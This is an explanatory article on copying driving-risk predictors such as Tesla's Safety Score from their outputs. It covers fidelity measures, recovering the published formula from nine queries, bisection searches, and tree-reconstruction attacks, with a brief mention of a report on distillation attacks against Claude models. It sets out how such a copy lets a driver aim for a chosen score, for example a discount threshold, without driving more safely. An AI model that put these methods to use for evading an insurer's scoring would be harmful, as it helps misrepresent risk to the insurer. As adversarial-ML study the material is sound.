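# Copying a driving-risk predictor through its outputs and using the copy to reach a chosen score

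## What driving-risk predictors do and what an outsider can see

A driving-risk predictor is a model that turns measurements of a driver, a trip or a stretch of road into an estimate of crash risk, or into a score derived from that estimate. Car insurers use such models to set premiums, and road authorities use them to judge where a crash is likely in the next few minutes. Each measurement is called a feature. Examples include the share of a driver's braking that is hard and the average speed on a section of motorway over the last five minutes.

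Most drivers rated by a predictor see only their score. But someone who collects enough inputs and their corresponding outputs can train a second model to give nearly the same scores, then search that model for input changes that would produce a chosen score. How practical this is depends a good deal on what inputs the predictor uses, who can change them, and who can see the outputs.

### Scores for drivers

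Insurers build driver scores from telematics, the data that a car, a plug-in device or a phone app records during ordinary driving. *Judge Me in Context* (Moosavi and Ramnath, 2023) describes one such system. It takes each trip as a series of time-stamped speeds, headings and positions and turns it into a grid with, for example, speed along one side and acceleration along the other. Each cell records how often the car was in that combination. Separate grids cover different road types, turns, and day or night. The system then compares a driver's grids with those of drivers who have had no accident or violation on record for ten years, and a classifier uses the differences to place the driver in a low-, medium- or high-risk group.

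The data came from a major insurer and covered five American cities. The researchers' only evidence of how safely each driver drove was a count of accidents and violations over five years. They call these counts weak labels, since a clean record doesn't prove that someone drives safely. They therefore clustered drivers who deviated from the safe group in similar ways, and labelled each cluster by its members' records. So the classifier estimates which group a driver resembles, which only indirectly indicates the driver's own chance of crashing.

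Drivers have considerable control over the inputs to a score like this, through their speed, braking and hour of travel, but less over traffic or the route to work. The insurer sees the score, and often the driver does too, because an insurer that hopes to change behaviour has to show people how they are doing. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes the carmaker's score, a number from 0 to 100 that drivers can see in its phone app. Tesla also sells insurance priced partly on this score, along with the car's model, the home address, the miles driven and the cover chosen. A new customer starts with an assumed score of 90, and after that a higher score lowers the monthly premium. In California the score does not affect the price, and policyholders can opt in to it for educational purposes only.

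### Models of road sections and of crash severity

A road-section model rates a place and time, regardless of who is driving. *Real-time Secondary Crash Likelihood Prediction Excluding Post Primary Crash Features* (Han, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) presents one for secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion caused by an earlier crash. The model takes 22 variables for each road segment: traffic speed, volume and occupancy, how much these fluctuate, the weather, and fixed road features such as the speed limit and number of lanes. It outputs a likelihood between 0 and 1.

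The model runs in a regional traffic management centre in central Florida. When a crash happens on one of three freeways, the system estimates the likelihood of a secondary crash on that segment and the five segments upstream every minute for two hours. It alerts traffic managers when a likelihood passes a threshold. Between 1 November and 18 December 2023, with the threshold at 0.9, it detected 19 of 24 secondary crashes (79%), with a false alarm rate of 0.34. On held-out historical data, it had detected 91%, with a false alarm rate of 0.20. Twenty-four crashes are too few to show how much of that drop in performance is real, but models usually perform worse in deployment than in testing.

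A single driver can barely affect these inputs. One car hardly changes a five-minute average on a busy freeway, and no one can change the rainfall. The road authority has real influence because it can change speed limits or hold cars back at the ramps. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) combines a risk model for stretches where merging and exiting traffic cross with automatic control of speed limits and ramp signals, so the risk estimate goes to a controller rather than a human operator. An outsider would see at most the effect, a lower speed limit on the overhead sign, and would have to guess the estimate behind it.

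Crash-severity models take a crash that has already happened and estimate how bad it was. They are only loosely driving-risk predictors, because they don't estimate how likely the crash was. Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, trained one on Ohio police reports covering about 2.3 million vehicles over six years. It separates vehicles in which someone died or had a suspected serious injury from the rest. The final model uses 17 features, including the type of location, the posted speed, the age of the youngest occupant and what the vehicle was doing just before the crash. Given a random severe case and a random non-severe one, it ranks the severe one higher about 85% of the time.

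Here a police officer fills in most of the inputs at the roadside, after the event. Researchers and safety planners look at the output, and no individual's bill depends on it. Castellani and colleagues also published their cleaned data set, so an outsider who wanted such a model could train one directly without copying theirs.

That leaves driver scores as the natural ones to copy, because the person rated supplies the inputs, sees the output and can gain or lose money depending on it.

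### Tesla's Safety Score 3.0

Tesla's score is a good running example because Tesla, unusually, publishes the formula. Anyone with a pocket calculator can check a claim about copying the score or steering it toward a chosen value. The current version, 3.0, has seven features, which Tesla calls Safety Factors. The descriptions in the table follow the version 2.2 definitions in Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. Tesla's listed changes for version 3.0 concern the weights of the night hours and miles driven under Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its driver-assistance system.

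| Safety Factor (x) | What it measures | Published factor | Natural logarithm (b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking | Of the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g, the percentage above 0.3 g | 1.25903299 | 0.2303 |
| Aggressive turning | Of the time spent turning at more than 0.2 g, the percentage above 0.4 g | 1.00776995 | 0.0077 |
| Unsafe following | At 50 mph or more, of the time less than 3 seconds from the car ahead, the percentage under 1 second | 1.00189173 | 0.0019 |
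| Forced disengagement | 1 if the car shut off Autosteer or FSD after three warnings to an inattentive driver, otherwise 0 | 1.18097634 | 0.1663 |
| Late-night driving | Percentage of driving time between 11 pm and 4 am, weighted by the hour | 1.03013387 | 0.0297 |
| Excessive speeding | Percentage of driving time above 85 mph, or 20% faster than a nearby car ahead | 1.03980607 | 0.0390 |
| Unbuckled driving | Percentage of driving time above 10 mph without the driver's seat belt | 1.01098983 | 0.0109 |

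The calculation has two steps. Tesla first works out a predicted collision frequency (PCF), the number of collisions to expect per million miles driven without FSD. Each published factor f is raised to the power of the driver's value x, and the results are multiplied together with a constant:

PCF = 0.32781770 × f₁^x₁ × f₂^x₂ × … × f₇^x₇

A straight-line conversion then gives the score S:

S = 118.82842732 − 57.43566398 × PCF

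The percentages enter the formula as plain numbers, so 2% hard braking means x = 2. Values in one of Tesla's footnotes confirm this. Older cars cannot measure following distance, so Tesla gives them a default of 22.0% and replaces the first constant in the conversion with 119.62719638. With that constant, entering 22 for unsafe following and zero for the rest gives a score within a thousandth of a point of 100, while entering 0.22 would not.

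The formula becomes easier to handle after one piece of algebra. Any f^x equals exp(x · ln f), so a product of seven powers is the exponential of a single sum. Write b for the natural logarithm of each published factor, as in the last column of the table, and multiply the two constants: 57.43566398 × 0.32781770 = 18.828. The whole score is then

S = 118.828 − 18.828 · exp(Σ bᵢxᵢ)

For a driver with zero on every factor, the sum is 0 and its exponential is 1, so S = 118.828 − 18.828 = 100. This perfect score corresponds to the lowest risk the formula can express, a predicted collision frequency of 0.328 per million miles, or about one collision in three million miles.

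A more ordinary day might have 1% hard braking, 2% aggressive turning, 20% unsafe following, 1% speeding and nothing else. The sum is 0.2303 + 0.0155 + 0.0378 + 0.0390 = 0.3227, its exponential is 1.381, and the score is 92.8. Most of the loss comes from the braking. On an otherwise clean day, 1% hard braking alone gives 95.1, while following too closely for 100% of the measured time gives 96.1. The coefficients show which percentages need the smallest change to gain a point, but they don't rank the habits by danger, because the percentages have different natural ranges (few people brake hard even 5% of the time).

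The exponential also makes the factors interact. The first percentage point of hard braking lowers the score by 4.9 points and the second by 6.1, and any bad habit lowers it more on a day when the driving is already bad. The score would reach 0 at a sum of 1.84, which 8% hard braking would be enough to produce on its own. Version 2.2 capped the hard-braking percentage at 5.2% and had similar caps on the other percentages. The examples here are well below these caps, except for the one with 100% unsafe following.

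For the main score, Tesla averages up to 30 of these daily scores, weighted by miles driven manually. It then blends in miles driven under FSD, scoring each as 100. A driver with a manual average of 92.8 who drives half their miles under FSD gets a main score of 96.4.

Tesla also changes the formula from time to time, so a copy of the Safety Score reproduces only one version of it. An early version had five factors, version 2.1 had eight, and version 2.2 dropped forward-collision warnings, leaving seven. The published factor for hard braking rose from 1.127 in the early version to 1.183, then 1.236, and is now 1.259. Tesla moved insured drivers to version 2.2 when their policies renewed, so two drivers could drive identically on the same day and get different scores.

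### Queries and copies

Most insurers do not publish their formulas. A predictor is a black box if people can see its outputs but not its formula, parameters or training data. SC Media's *4 key takeaways from NIST's new guide on AI cyber threats* describes the usual scale: a white-box attacker knows the full system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it (perhaps the type of model but not its parameters), and a black-box attacker has the same access as any member of the public. The security literature uses "attacker" whatever the person's motive, so the word covers a curious policyholder as well as a fraudster. The Safety Score is a white box on this scale because its formula is published, but it can serve as an example of a black box if we imagine a driver who has not seen the formula.

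A black-box attacker works by querying the predictor. A query is one input for which the attacker learns the predictor's output. The glossary entry *query access*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as the capability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions. Building a copy from these outputs is called model extraction, and the copy is called a surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classifies model extraction as a breach of privacy because it exposes the model itself, which is meant to be secret. It classifies evasion, the choice of inputs that make a model go wrong, as a breach of integrity. A driver who copies a predictor and then uses the copy to raise their score without driving more safely would be carrying out extraction and then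 evasion. Whether a copy counts as a surrogate depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it agrees with the original, which can be measured in several ways.

Security researchers usually assume that an attacker can submit queries to an interface. Suppose an insurer ran a web service that accepted seven numbers and returned a score. An attacker could send a 1 for hard braking and zeros for the other six numbers, and get back 95.1. Changing the 1 to a 2 would return 89.0, so the attacker could isolate the effect of hard braking in seconds. The inputs would not have to describe a real trip.

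Queries made by driving are much less informative. Tesla updates the day's score after each trip and fixes it at the end of the day, so a month of driving gives about thirty final scores. A driver who records the running score after every trip gets some extra readings, but each covers the whole day so far and overlaps with the one before. The driver also cannot change one feature while holding the others fixed. A day of heavy traffic brings close following and hard braking together, and thirty days of the same commute may be thirty near-copies of one query. To learn how a very bad value affects the score, the driver would have to drive that badly on a public road and endanger other people.

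The quality of a driven query also depends on how much of the input the driver can see. Tesla's app displays the percentage for each factor next to the score, so the driver sees both the input and the output. If a scheme showed only the score, drivers would have to estimate their own hard braking, and any error in the estimate would carry over into the surrogate. Driven queries still have an advantage for the attacker because they look the same as a customer's ordinary driving.

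### Which score someone might want

The target score is the output the attacker wants. For a policyholder, the obvious target is the best possible score, which means a higher number on Tesla's scale and a lower one on any scale that reports risk directly. More rarely, someone wants a higher risk estimate. Residents who want a dangerous junction rebuilt would welcome a rise in its estimated risk, and a safety tester may look for small changes that turn a low estimate into a high one.

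A driver has reason to aim for an exact score when a reward depends on a threshold. If an insurer gives 10% off to everyone with a score of 90 or more, a driver at 84 gains nothing by reaching 89, and a driver at 90 gains nothing by reaching 97, so the sensible aim is 90 with a small margin for error. A driver who misses the discount and asks what would have been enough has the same target, even with no intention of cheating. Tesla's own premiums fall as the score rises, and Tesla describes no such threshold for them, but in October 2021 it used one to decide which drivers got a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99* (Nedelea, 2021) reported that version 10.2 had gone only to drivers with a perfect Safety Score of 100 and that version 10.3 extended access to those with 99, so a driver with 98 still didn't qualify.

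## What counts as a copy, and how a simple score can be recovered exactly

A driver who wants to know how to raise a score from 84 to 90 needs a copy that agrees closely with the insurer's predictor, even where the predictor is wrong about the danger, because the discount depends on the score. This agreement is called fidelity, and how high it appears depends on the measure and the test inputs.

### Fidelity, accuracy and functional equivalence

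*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy and fidelity with almost the same formula. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the surrogate's answer equals the true answer, and fidelity is the share on which it equals the original model's answer.

A model can predict crash risk more accurately than the model it is meant to copy and still be a poor copy. Tesla's Safety Score takes off only 3.9 points for a day spent entirely too close to the car ahead. Suppose new crash data showed that tailgating is far more dangerous than this implies. A model trained on that data would be more accurate than Tesla's, but it would badly predict the Safety Score of a driver who tailgates.

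Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, connect the choice of measure to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants a working product without paying to develop it cares about accuracy, and doesn't mind if the copy avoids the original's mistakes. Someone who wants to study the model to attack it later needs fidelity, which means the copy must reproduce those mistakes too. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, make the same distinction for models of income, credit and criminal records, whose inputs are columns in a table, like a driver's percentages. A driver with a target score wants fidelity, because the original model will assign the score, mistakes included.

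The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. The copy's internal parameters can still differ from the original's. Jagielski and colleagues point out that many different neural networks produce identical outputs, so an attacker who sees only outputs can't tell which one is the original.

Functional equivalence is also hard to establish by testing. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that return zero except in a region so small that finding it can take an enormous number of queries. A driving score could have the same problem. If an insurer secretly took 20 points off for one exact combination of three percentages, each recorded as a whole number from 0 to 100, a copy without that rule would be right on all but one of the 101³ (about 1.03 million) combinations. In the worst case, an attacker would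 have to try every combination to find the difference. An attacker who already knows the form of the model can rule out such hidden exceptions, which is why exact recovery starts from a known form.

### Measuring agreement between two scores

Counting exact matches works for labels such as "low risk" and "high risk" but works badly for scores with decimals, because a copy that gives 92.81 where the original gives 92.80 would count as wrong. Two other measures suit a numerical score better. Here, S(x) is the real score on input x and Ŝ(x) is the surrogate's score.

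The mean absolute difference is the average size of the error over n test inputs, in points:

(1/n) × Σ |Ŝ(x) − S(x)|

The other measure is the share of inputs on which the two scores agree within some tolerance. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − δ of the set. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, for example, the scores must agree within half a point on at least 90% of the inputs. If both are zero and the set is finite, the scores must agree exactly on every input.

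Both measures depend on the choice of test inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports error on two sets, one that resembles the model's training data and one drawn evenly from the whole range of possible inputs. An evenly drawn set can make a poor copy of a driving score look accurate. In the Safety Score formula, leaving aside any cap on the percentage, 8% hard braking is enough to bring the score down to 0. If hard braking ranges evenly from 0 to 100%, about 92% of the inputs have more than 8%, so a copy that always returned 0 would match the real score on at least that share of them.

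Testing on realistic days avoids this, but a good average can still hide an error at the score that matters. Take a crude copy of the Safety Score that replaces the curve for hard braking with a straight line through the real scores at 0% and 1%. The line falls by 4.877 points for each percentage point of hard braking. Now test it on twenty days with no other bad habits:

| Hard braking | Number of days | Real score | Copy's score |
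| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.5% | 6 | 97.70 | 97.56 |
| 1% | 4 | 95.12 | 95.12 |
| 2% | 2 | 88.98 | 90.25 |

The mean absolute difference is 0.17 points, and the scores agree within half a point on 18 of the 20 days. The copy therefore just meets the (0.5, 0.1) standard. But if a discount starts at 90, the copy is wrong about both days near the threshold. Its scores for them are just above 90, while the real scores are a point below. A driver who relied on the copy would think 2.05% hard braking was acceptable, but the real limit is 1.85%.

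So a driver with a target of 90 should test the copy on days that score close to 90, even if they are rare. The worst error on those days is more informative than the average error over a month of mostly clean driving.

### Training data and permitted copies

Extracting a model doesn't necessarily reveal the records it was trained on. NIST (2025) lists model extraction separately from data reconstruction (recovering training records), membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) and property inference (learning general facts about the training data). Someone who recovered the constants in Tesla's formula would know how much hard braking lowers the score, but would learn nothing about any particular driver's trips.

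Copying some models also exposes their training data. The formula for a kernel logistic regression model, for example, contains some of its training examples. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits, and solving for its parameters produced recognisable versions of the images. Copying a model can also mean that a later attack on the data needs fewer queries. For a face-recognition model trained on 40 people, Tramèr and colleagues estimated that reconstructing all the faces directly from the model would take around 800,000 queries. Copying the model first took about 41,000, and the reconstruction could then run entirely on the copy.

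Distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), is technically close to extraction. Oliynyk and colleagues note that it usually assumes full access to the teacher and its training data, though some versions use only the teacher's outputs and could be used equally well to steal a model. An insurer that trained a small version of its own predictor to run on customers' phones would be distilling it. Extraction differs because the model's owner has not permitted the copying. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and gives the example of AI developers who make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But it accuses three rival developers of breaching Anthropic's terms of service by generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude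 models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Solving for the parameters

If the attacker knows a model's form but not its parameters, each exact output gives an equation in those parameters. Suppose a score is a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. An input of all zeros returns a. Setting only x₁ to 1 returns a + b₁, and setting only x₂ to 1 returns a + b₂. These three queries determine all three parameters exactly. In general, a model with k unknown parameters needs about k well-chosen outputs.

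An early version of this idea, in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005), worked on classifiers that output only yes or no, such as a spam filter that blocks a message or lets it through. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. For features that vary continuously, the attacker starts with two inputs that produce opposite outputs and changes one into the other, a feature at a time, until the output flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts this feature, repeatedly halving the interval, to find a point almost exactly at the threshold. After moving the feature one unit away from that point, the attacker measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the output again. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.

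A simplified version of the attack would work on a discount for Safety Scores of 90 or more, even if drivers never saw their scores. In the formula, a score of at least 90 means the sum Σ bᵢxᵢ is no more than 0.426, so the discount follows a linear rule. On an otherwise clean day, a driver loses the discount at 1.85% hard braking or 10.9% speeding, so hard braking has 5.9 times the weight of speeding. Finding either limit to within 0.01 of a percentage point takes about eleven queries, each halving the range, which starts at 0 to 20%. (Unsafe following can't remove the discount by itself even at 100%, so the attacker would have to test it on a day already close to the limit.) The resulting rule predicts who gets the discount but can't distinguish a score of 91 from a score of 99.

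A spammer only wants a message that gets through with few changes, so Lowd and Meek didn't need a perfect copy of the filter. They tested two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The features were mostly the presence or absence of words, so they couldn't use a method that halves an interval and instead searched directly for a small set of changes. With a list of 23,000 dictionary words, the median search took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. Lists of 1,000 words reduced the median to between 9,000 and 25,000. In over half of the successful runs, the message needed at most 17% more changes than the best one available. Their open questions include when an adversary could reverse engineer car insurance rates.

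Insurance rates are numbers, and a number usually reveals much more than a yes or a no. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the difference on the commercial prediction services of 2016, which returned probabilities to many decimal places. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a driver will crash this year. It computes a weighted sum of d features plus a constant, w·x + β, and converts the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. The conversion is easy to undo:

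ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

Each probability therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. A logistic model with 22 features, the same number as the Florida model of secondary crashes, would need 23 queries.

On the two-class data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, extraction took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies chose the same class as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, the queries for one of these models would have cost less than ten cents.

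With more than two classes, the equations no longer have a closed-form solution, so the researchers used a numerical optimiser to find parameters that fit the answers. A model with c classes has c(d + 1) parameters, and that number of queries (260 on average and 650 for the largest model) was enough for a perfect match on the test inputs. Fewer queries can be nearly as good, because each one returns a probability for every class. For one five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test set.

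Tramèr and colleagues also used the method over the internet to copy two logistic models from Amazon's service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 in 149 seconds. They had trained both models themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's. The attacks show that the service's outputs were precise enough for extraction, but they don't show that anyone had stolen a customer's model. Some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries when they used only the predicted class, without the probabilities.

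The number of queries needed to recover a formula depends on how many unknown parameters it has, not on how much data was used to find them. Tesla says it derived its current formula from over 26.5 billion miles of driving, but if the formula were secret, nine exact scores would be enough to recover it.

### Recovering the Safety Score from nine observations

Suppose that Tesla had published the form of its score but none of the numbers. The attacker would know that

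S = A − B × f₁^x₁ × f₂^x₂ × … × f₇^x₇

where x₁ is hard braking and the other six features follow in the order of Tesla's list. There are nine unknowns: A, B and the seven factors. Suppose also that the attacker can query the web service imagined earlier, and that it returns exact scores.

Three of the nine queries vary hard braking and leave everything else at zero. Hard braking of 0, 1 and 2% gives scores of 100, 95.12 and 88.98. The attacker subtracts each score from the one before, which removes A:

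100 − 95.12 = B × (f₁ − 1) = 4.877

95.12 − 88.98 = B × f₁ × (f₁ − 1) = 6.141

The differences come from the unrounded scores. The second expression is f₁ times the first, so dividing 6.141 by 4.877 gives f₁ = 1.259, the published factor for hard braking. The first difference then gives B = 4.877 / 0.259 = 18.83. A clean day scores A − B = 100, so A = 118.83. These three observations determine the whole curve for hard braking, including percentages the attacker never tried.

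Each of the other factors now takes one query. Aggressive turning of 10%, with everything else at zero, gives a score of 98.485. The attacker works backwards from it:

f₂^10 = (A − S) / B = (118.828 − 98.485) / 18.828 = 1.0805

The tenth root is 1.00777, as published. 10% is a better choice than 1% because a larger effect is easier to measure. Forced disengagement can only be 0 or 1, so the attacker enters 1, gets 96.593, and finds the factor 1.181 without taking a root. Four more queries give the factors for unsafe following, late-night driving, speeding and unbuckled driving, bringing the total to nine queries.

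The resulting copy is functionally equivalent to the original, apart from rounding in the arithmetic and any caps on the percentages. It gives 92.8 for the ordinary day worked through earlier, which mixed braking, turning, following and speeding, even though none of the nine queries combined two habits.

The copy still lacks some of what Tesla publishes, because Tesla's two formulas have ten constants and the attacker recovers only nine numbers. One of the nine, B, is the product of 0.3278, the predicted collision frequency of a clean day, and 57.44, which converts collision frequencies into points. The attacker can't separate these two constants, since every score would stay the same if Tesla doubled one and halved the other. The attacker can work out that 2% hard braking multiplies the predicted collision frequency by 1.585, but can't tell from the scores what the frequency is. Someone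 who only wants a higher score doesn't need to know it.

### The assumptions behind the recovery

Carlini and colleagues say their attack on neural networks requires, among other things, knowing the architecture, being able to submit any input, and receiving complete and precise outputs. The nine-observation recovery has much the same requirements, and a real driver would have trouble meeting most of them.

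The attacker must know the form of the score. Nine suitable observations will usually produce nine parameters even if the assumed form is wrong, so the fit is not evidence that the form is right. A tenth query can test the form. The recovered formula predicts a score of 81.25 for 3% hard braking, and a different result would show that the form is wrong or that a cap applies. This method doesn't work when the attacker can't write down the form, as with most tree ensembles and neural networks, because there are no equations to solve.

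The outputs must also be exact. The factor for hard braking comes from the ratio of two small differences, so a modest error in any of the three scores, even one from rounding, can distort it. Errors in A and B then spread to the other factors.

Varying one feature at a time makes the arithmetic easy, but the attacker doesn't strictly need it. Once A and B are known, any day's score can be turned into a linear equation:

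ln((A − S) / B) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Each b is the logarithm of a factor. Seven days of driving are enough to find all seven factors, as long as every day is scored with the same version of the formula and no day's percentages can be built by adding and scaling those of the other days. Days of a regular commute may meet these conditions but be so similar that small errors in the readings become large errors in the factors. If a feature is zero every day, the driver can't learn its factor, because it never affects the score. For example, someone who always wears a seat belt can't learn how much driving without one would change their score, but they don't need that factor to predict their own score.

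## Copying tree ensembles and neural networks from their answers

Nine observations are enough to recover the Safety Score because the attacker knows its form and lacks only nine numbers. Many risk models have no such short formula. A decision tree sends each input through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether hard braking is above 1%, and returns the value stored at the leaf where the chain ends. A random forest averages the results of many trees, and gradient boosting adds up the results of many small ones. To write equations for a forest, the attacker would need to know which features its trees test, in what order and at what thresholds, which is most of what the attacker is trying to find out.

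Each answer from a tree also reveals only the value of one leaf. The output stays the same unless a change in the input crosses a threshold, so there is no slope to measure.

A neural network does have a formula, but a long one. A small network that took Tesla's seven features and returned a single score, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, would have 9,345 unknown parameters. An attacker who can't meet the strict conditions for recovering a network exactly usually trains a surrogate on the outputs and accepts some error.

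### Fitting and testing a surrogate

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs in machine learning, describes the usual procedure. The attacker collects or invents inputs, obtains the predictor's outputs for them, and trains a surrogate on the input-output pairs. The attacker then compares the surrogate with the predictor on queries not used in training. If more queries are available, the attacker can use the current surrogate to choose new ones and train again. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that choosing queries this way reduces the total number of queries.

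The starting inputs should look like real ones, because a surrogate trained on evenly drawn percentages would get almost only scores of 0 and learn almost nothing about scores between 80 and 100. A driver can start from their own trips, and an attacker with no trips can use published statistics. *First to Possess His Statistics* (Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that generates queries from publicly available means and variances. Its copies performed as well as those from earlier attacks that needed real samples, and they improved when the attacker also normalised the features (put them on a common scale) in the same way as the original model. Scale matters for driving data too, since five percentage points is a very large change in hard braking but a small one in unsafe following.

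The attacker must also choose what type of model to train. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) compares three surrogates for tree models: a neural network, a tree model with default settings, and a tree model with exactly the target's settings. The tree models beat the neural network, probably because they divide up the inputs the same way as the target. Knowing the exact settings gave no advantage and sometimes slowed the surrogate down. An attacker therefore benefits from guessing that an insurer uses a forest, but gains little from guessing how deep its trees are.

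For a numerical score, *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* measures fidelity by R², which compares the surrogate's squared errors with the natural spread of the real scores:

R² = 1 − Σ(S − Ŝ)² / Σ(S − S̄)²

Here S̄ is the average real score. A perfect copy has an R² of 1, and a copy that always returns the average has an R² of 0. According to the paper, a fidelity figure is meaningless without the query budget, which the paper fixes at 500. R² can also make a copy look better than it is. In the last section's twenty-day test, the straight-line copy of the Safety Score has an R² of 0.985, but it puts both days with scores near 90 on the wrong side of the discount threshold.

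### Choosing the next query

An attacker learns the most from a query whose answer they can't already predict. One way to find such a query is to train several surrogates on the same data and look for inputs where they disagree.

Suppose a driver has seen scores only for clean days and days with 1% hard braking. A straight line and a curve that gets steeper, like Tesla's, both fit those scores. At 0.5% hard braking the two candidate copies differ by only 0.14 points, so a score there would barely help tell them apart. At 4% the line predicts 80.5 and the curve 71.5, so one score would show which is closer. A driver who won't brake dangerously to get that score has to rely on less informative ones.

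Choosing queries by disagreement can miss kinds of input that no surrogate has seen. If none has seen any night driving, for example, they may all make the same wrong guess about it, and the attacker will see no reason to ask. Choosing queries for coverage guards against this by spreading them over the plausible inputs. To do this, *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates candidates by mixing the feature values of two known inputs or altering those of one. It discards any candidate too far from the real examples it started with, then repeatedly picks the remaining candidate farthest from everything already in the pool.

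In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) aim instead to cover combinations of features. They divide each feature into eight bins and try to produce every pairing of bins for every pair of features about equally often. The six percentages in Tesla's formula form 15 pairs with 64 pairings each, or 960 pairings in all. Each day of driving covers one pairing per pair of features, so 64 well-chosen days could cover all 960 once. All combinations of the six features would take 262,144 days to cover. Covering only pairs relies on an assumption borrowed from software testing, that a system's important behaviour usually depends on only a few inputs at a time.

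Bisection, the halving search that Lowd and Meek used, works between any two inputs with different outputs. For example, a clean day earns the discount for scores of 90 or more, and a day with 4% hard braking and 10% speeding does not. The attacker first tries the day halfway between them, with 2% hard braking and 5% speeding. It doesn't earn the discount, so the boundary lies between that day and the clean one. The next try, with 1% and 2.5%, earns it. After eight queries, the attacker has narrowed the interval containing the boundary to 1/256 of the original distance, around 1.3% hard braking and 3.2% speeding. Each query is also a training example close to the boundary, where examples help a surrogate most.

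### Finding the splits of a tree

Bisection is especially useful against trees because every test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with one threshold. The boundaries between leaves therefore run parallel to the axes, and the attacker can search for them by changing one feature at a time.

A tree could imitate Tesla's curve for hard braking in flat steps, one for each percentage point, with each step set to the formula's score at its midpoint. Days below 1% would then score 97.70, days from 1 to 2% would score 92.23, and days from 2 to 3% would score 85.34. Queries at 0.4% and 2.6% return 97.70 and 85.34, so at least one split lies between them. A query at 1.5% returns 92.23, which differs from both, so at least one split lies on each side of it. Seven more queries on each side find the two splits to within 0.01 of a percentage point. That makes 17 queries in total, compared with three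 for the whole curve of the smooth formula.

The search can also miss a split when both ends of an interval have the same score, because the score may drop and recover in between. A split found on clean days may not exist on days with a lot of speeding, since another branch of the tree may handle those, so the attacker has to repeat the search in each region.

Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on whole trees from this kind of search. Khouna and colleagues explain that the attack needs every answer to include a unique identifier for the leaf, because otherwise two leaves that both return "low risk" look the same. A numerical score can serve as the identifier if every leaf has a different value. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that the attack should therefore work best on regression trees, which return numbers. A forest is harder to copy because its score is an average over many leaves, which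 identifies the combination but not the individual leaves in it.

Khouna and colleagues' own method, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, uses counterfactual explanations, which are nearby inputs that would have received a different output. For example, if a driver misses the discount with 2% hard braking on an otherwise clean day, the counterfactual explanation would be the same day with 1.85% hard braking.

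The attack starts with one box that covers all possible inputs. It queries the centre and gets the nearest counterfactual inside the box. Wherever the counterfactual differs from the centre, the model has a split, and the attack cuts the box in two there. It then repeats this on each piece. If a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same output, so the attack doesn't divide it further.

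In the researchers' example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature differs, so there is a split on it at 0.4. The next query, in the piece above that split, reveals a split on the first feature at 0.7.

When no boxes remain, the attacker knows that the copy is functionally equivalent to the original. Fitting a surrogate to examples can't provide that certainty, even if the surrogate matches the original on every test. The guarantee holds for single trees, forests and any other model whose decision boundaries run parallel to the axes.

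The attack can need many queries. In the worst case, the splits form something like a chessboard, and the attack has to visit every square. With six features and four splits on each, Khouna and colleagues' formula for the worst case gives 31,249 queries, while someone who already knew the tree could confirm it with 49. They prove that no other method that cuts boxes this way can do better in the worst case.

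Their tests on forests were far from the worst case. The forests predicted an outcome in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants:

| Trees in the forest | Average number of nodes | Average queries for an exact copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

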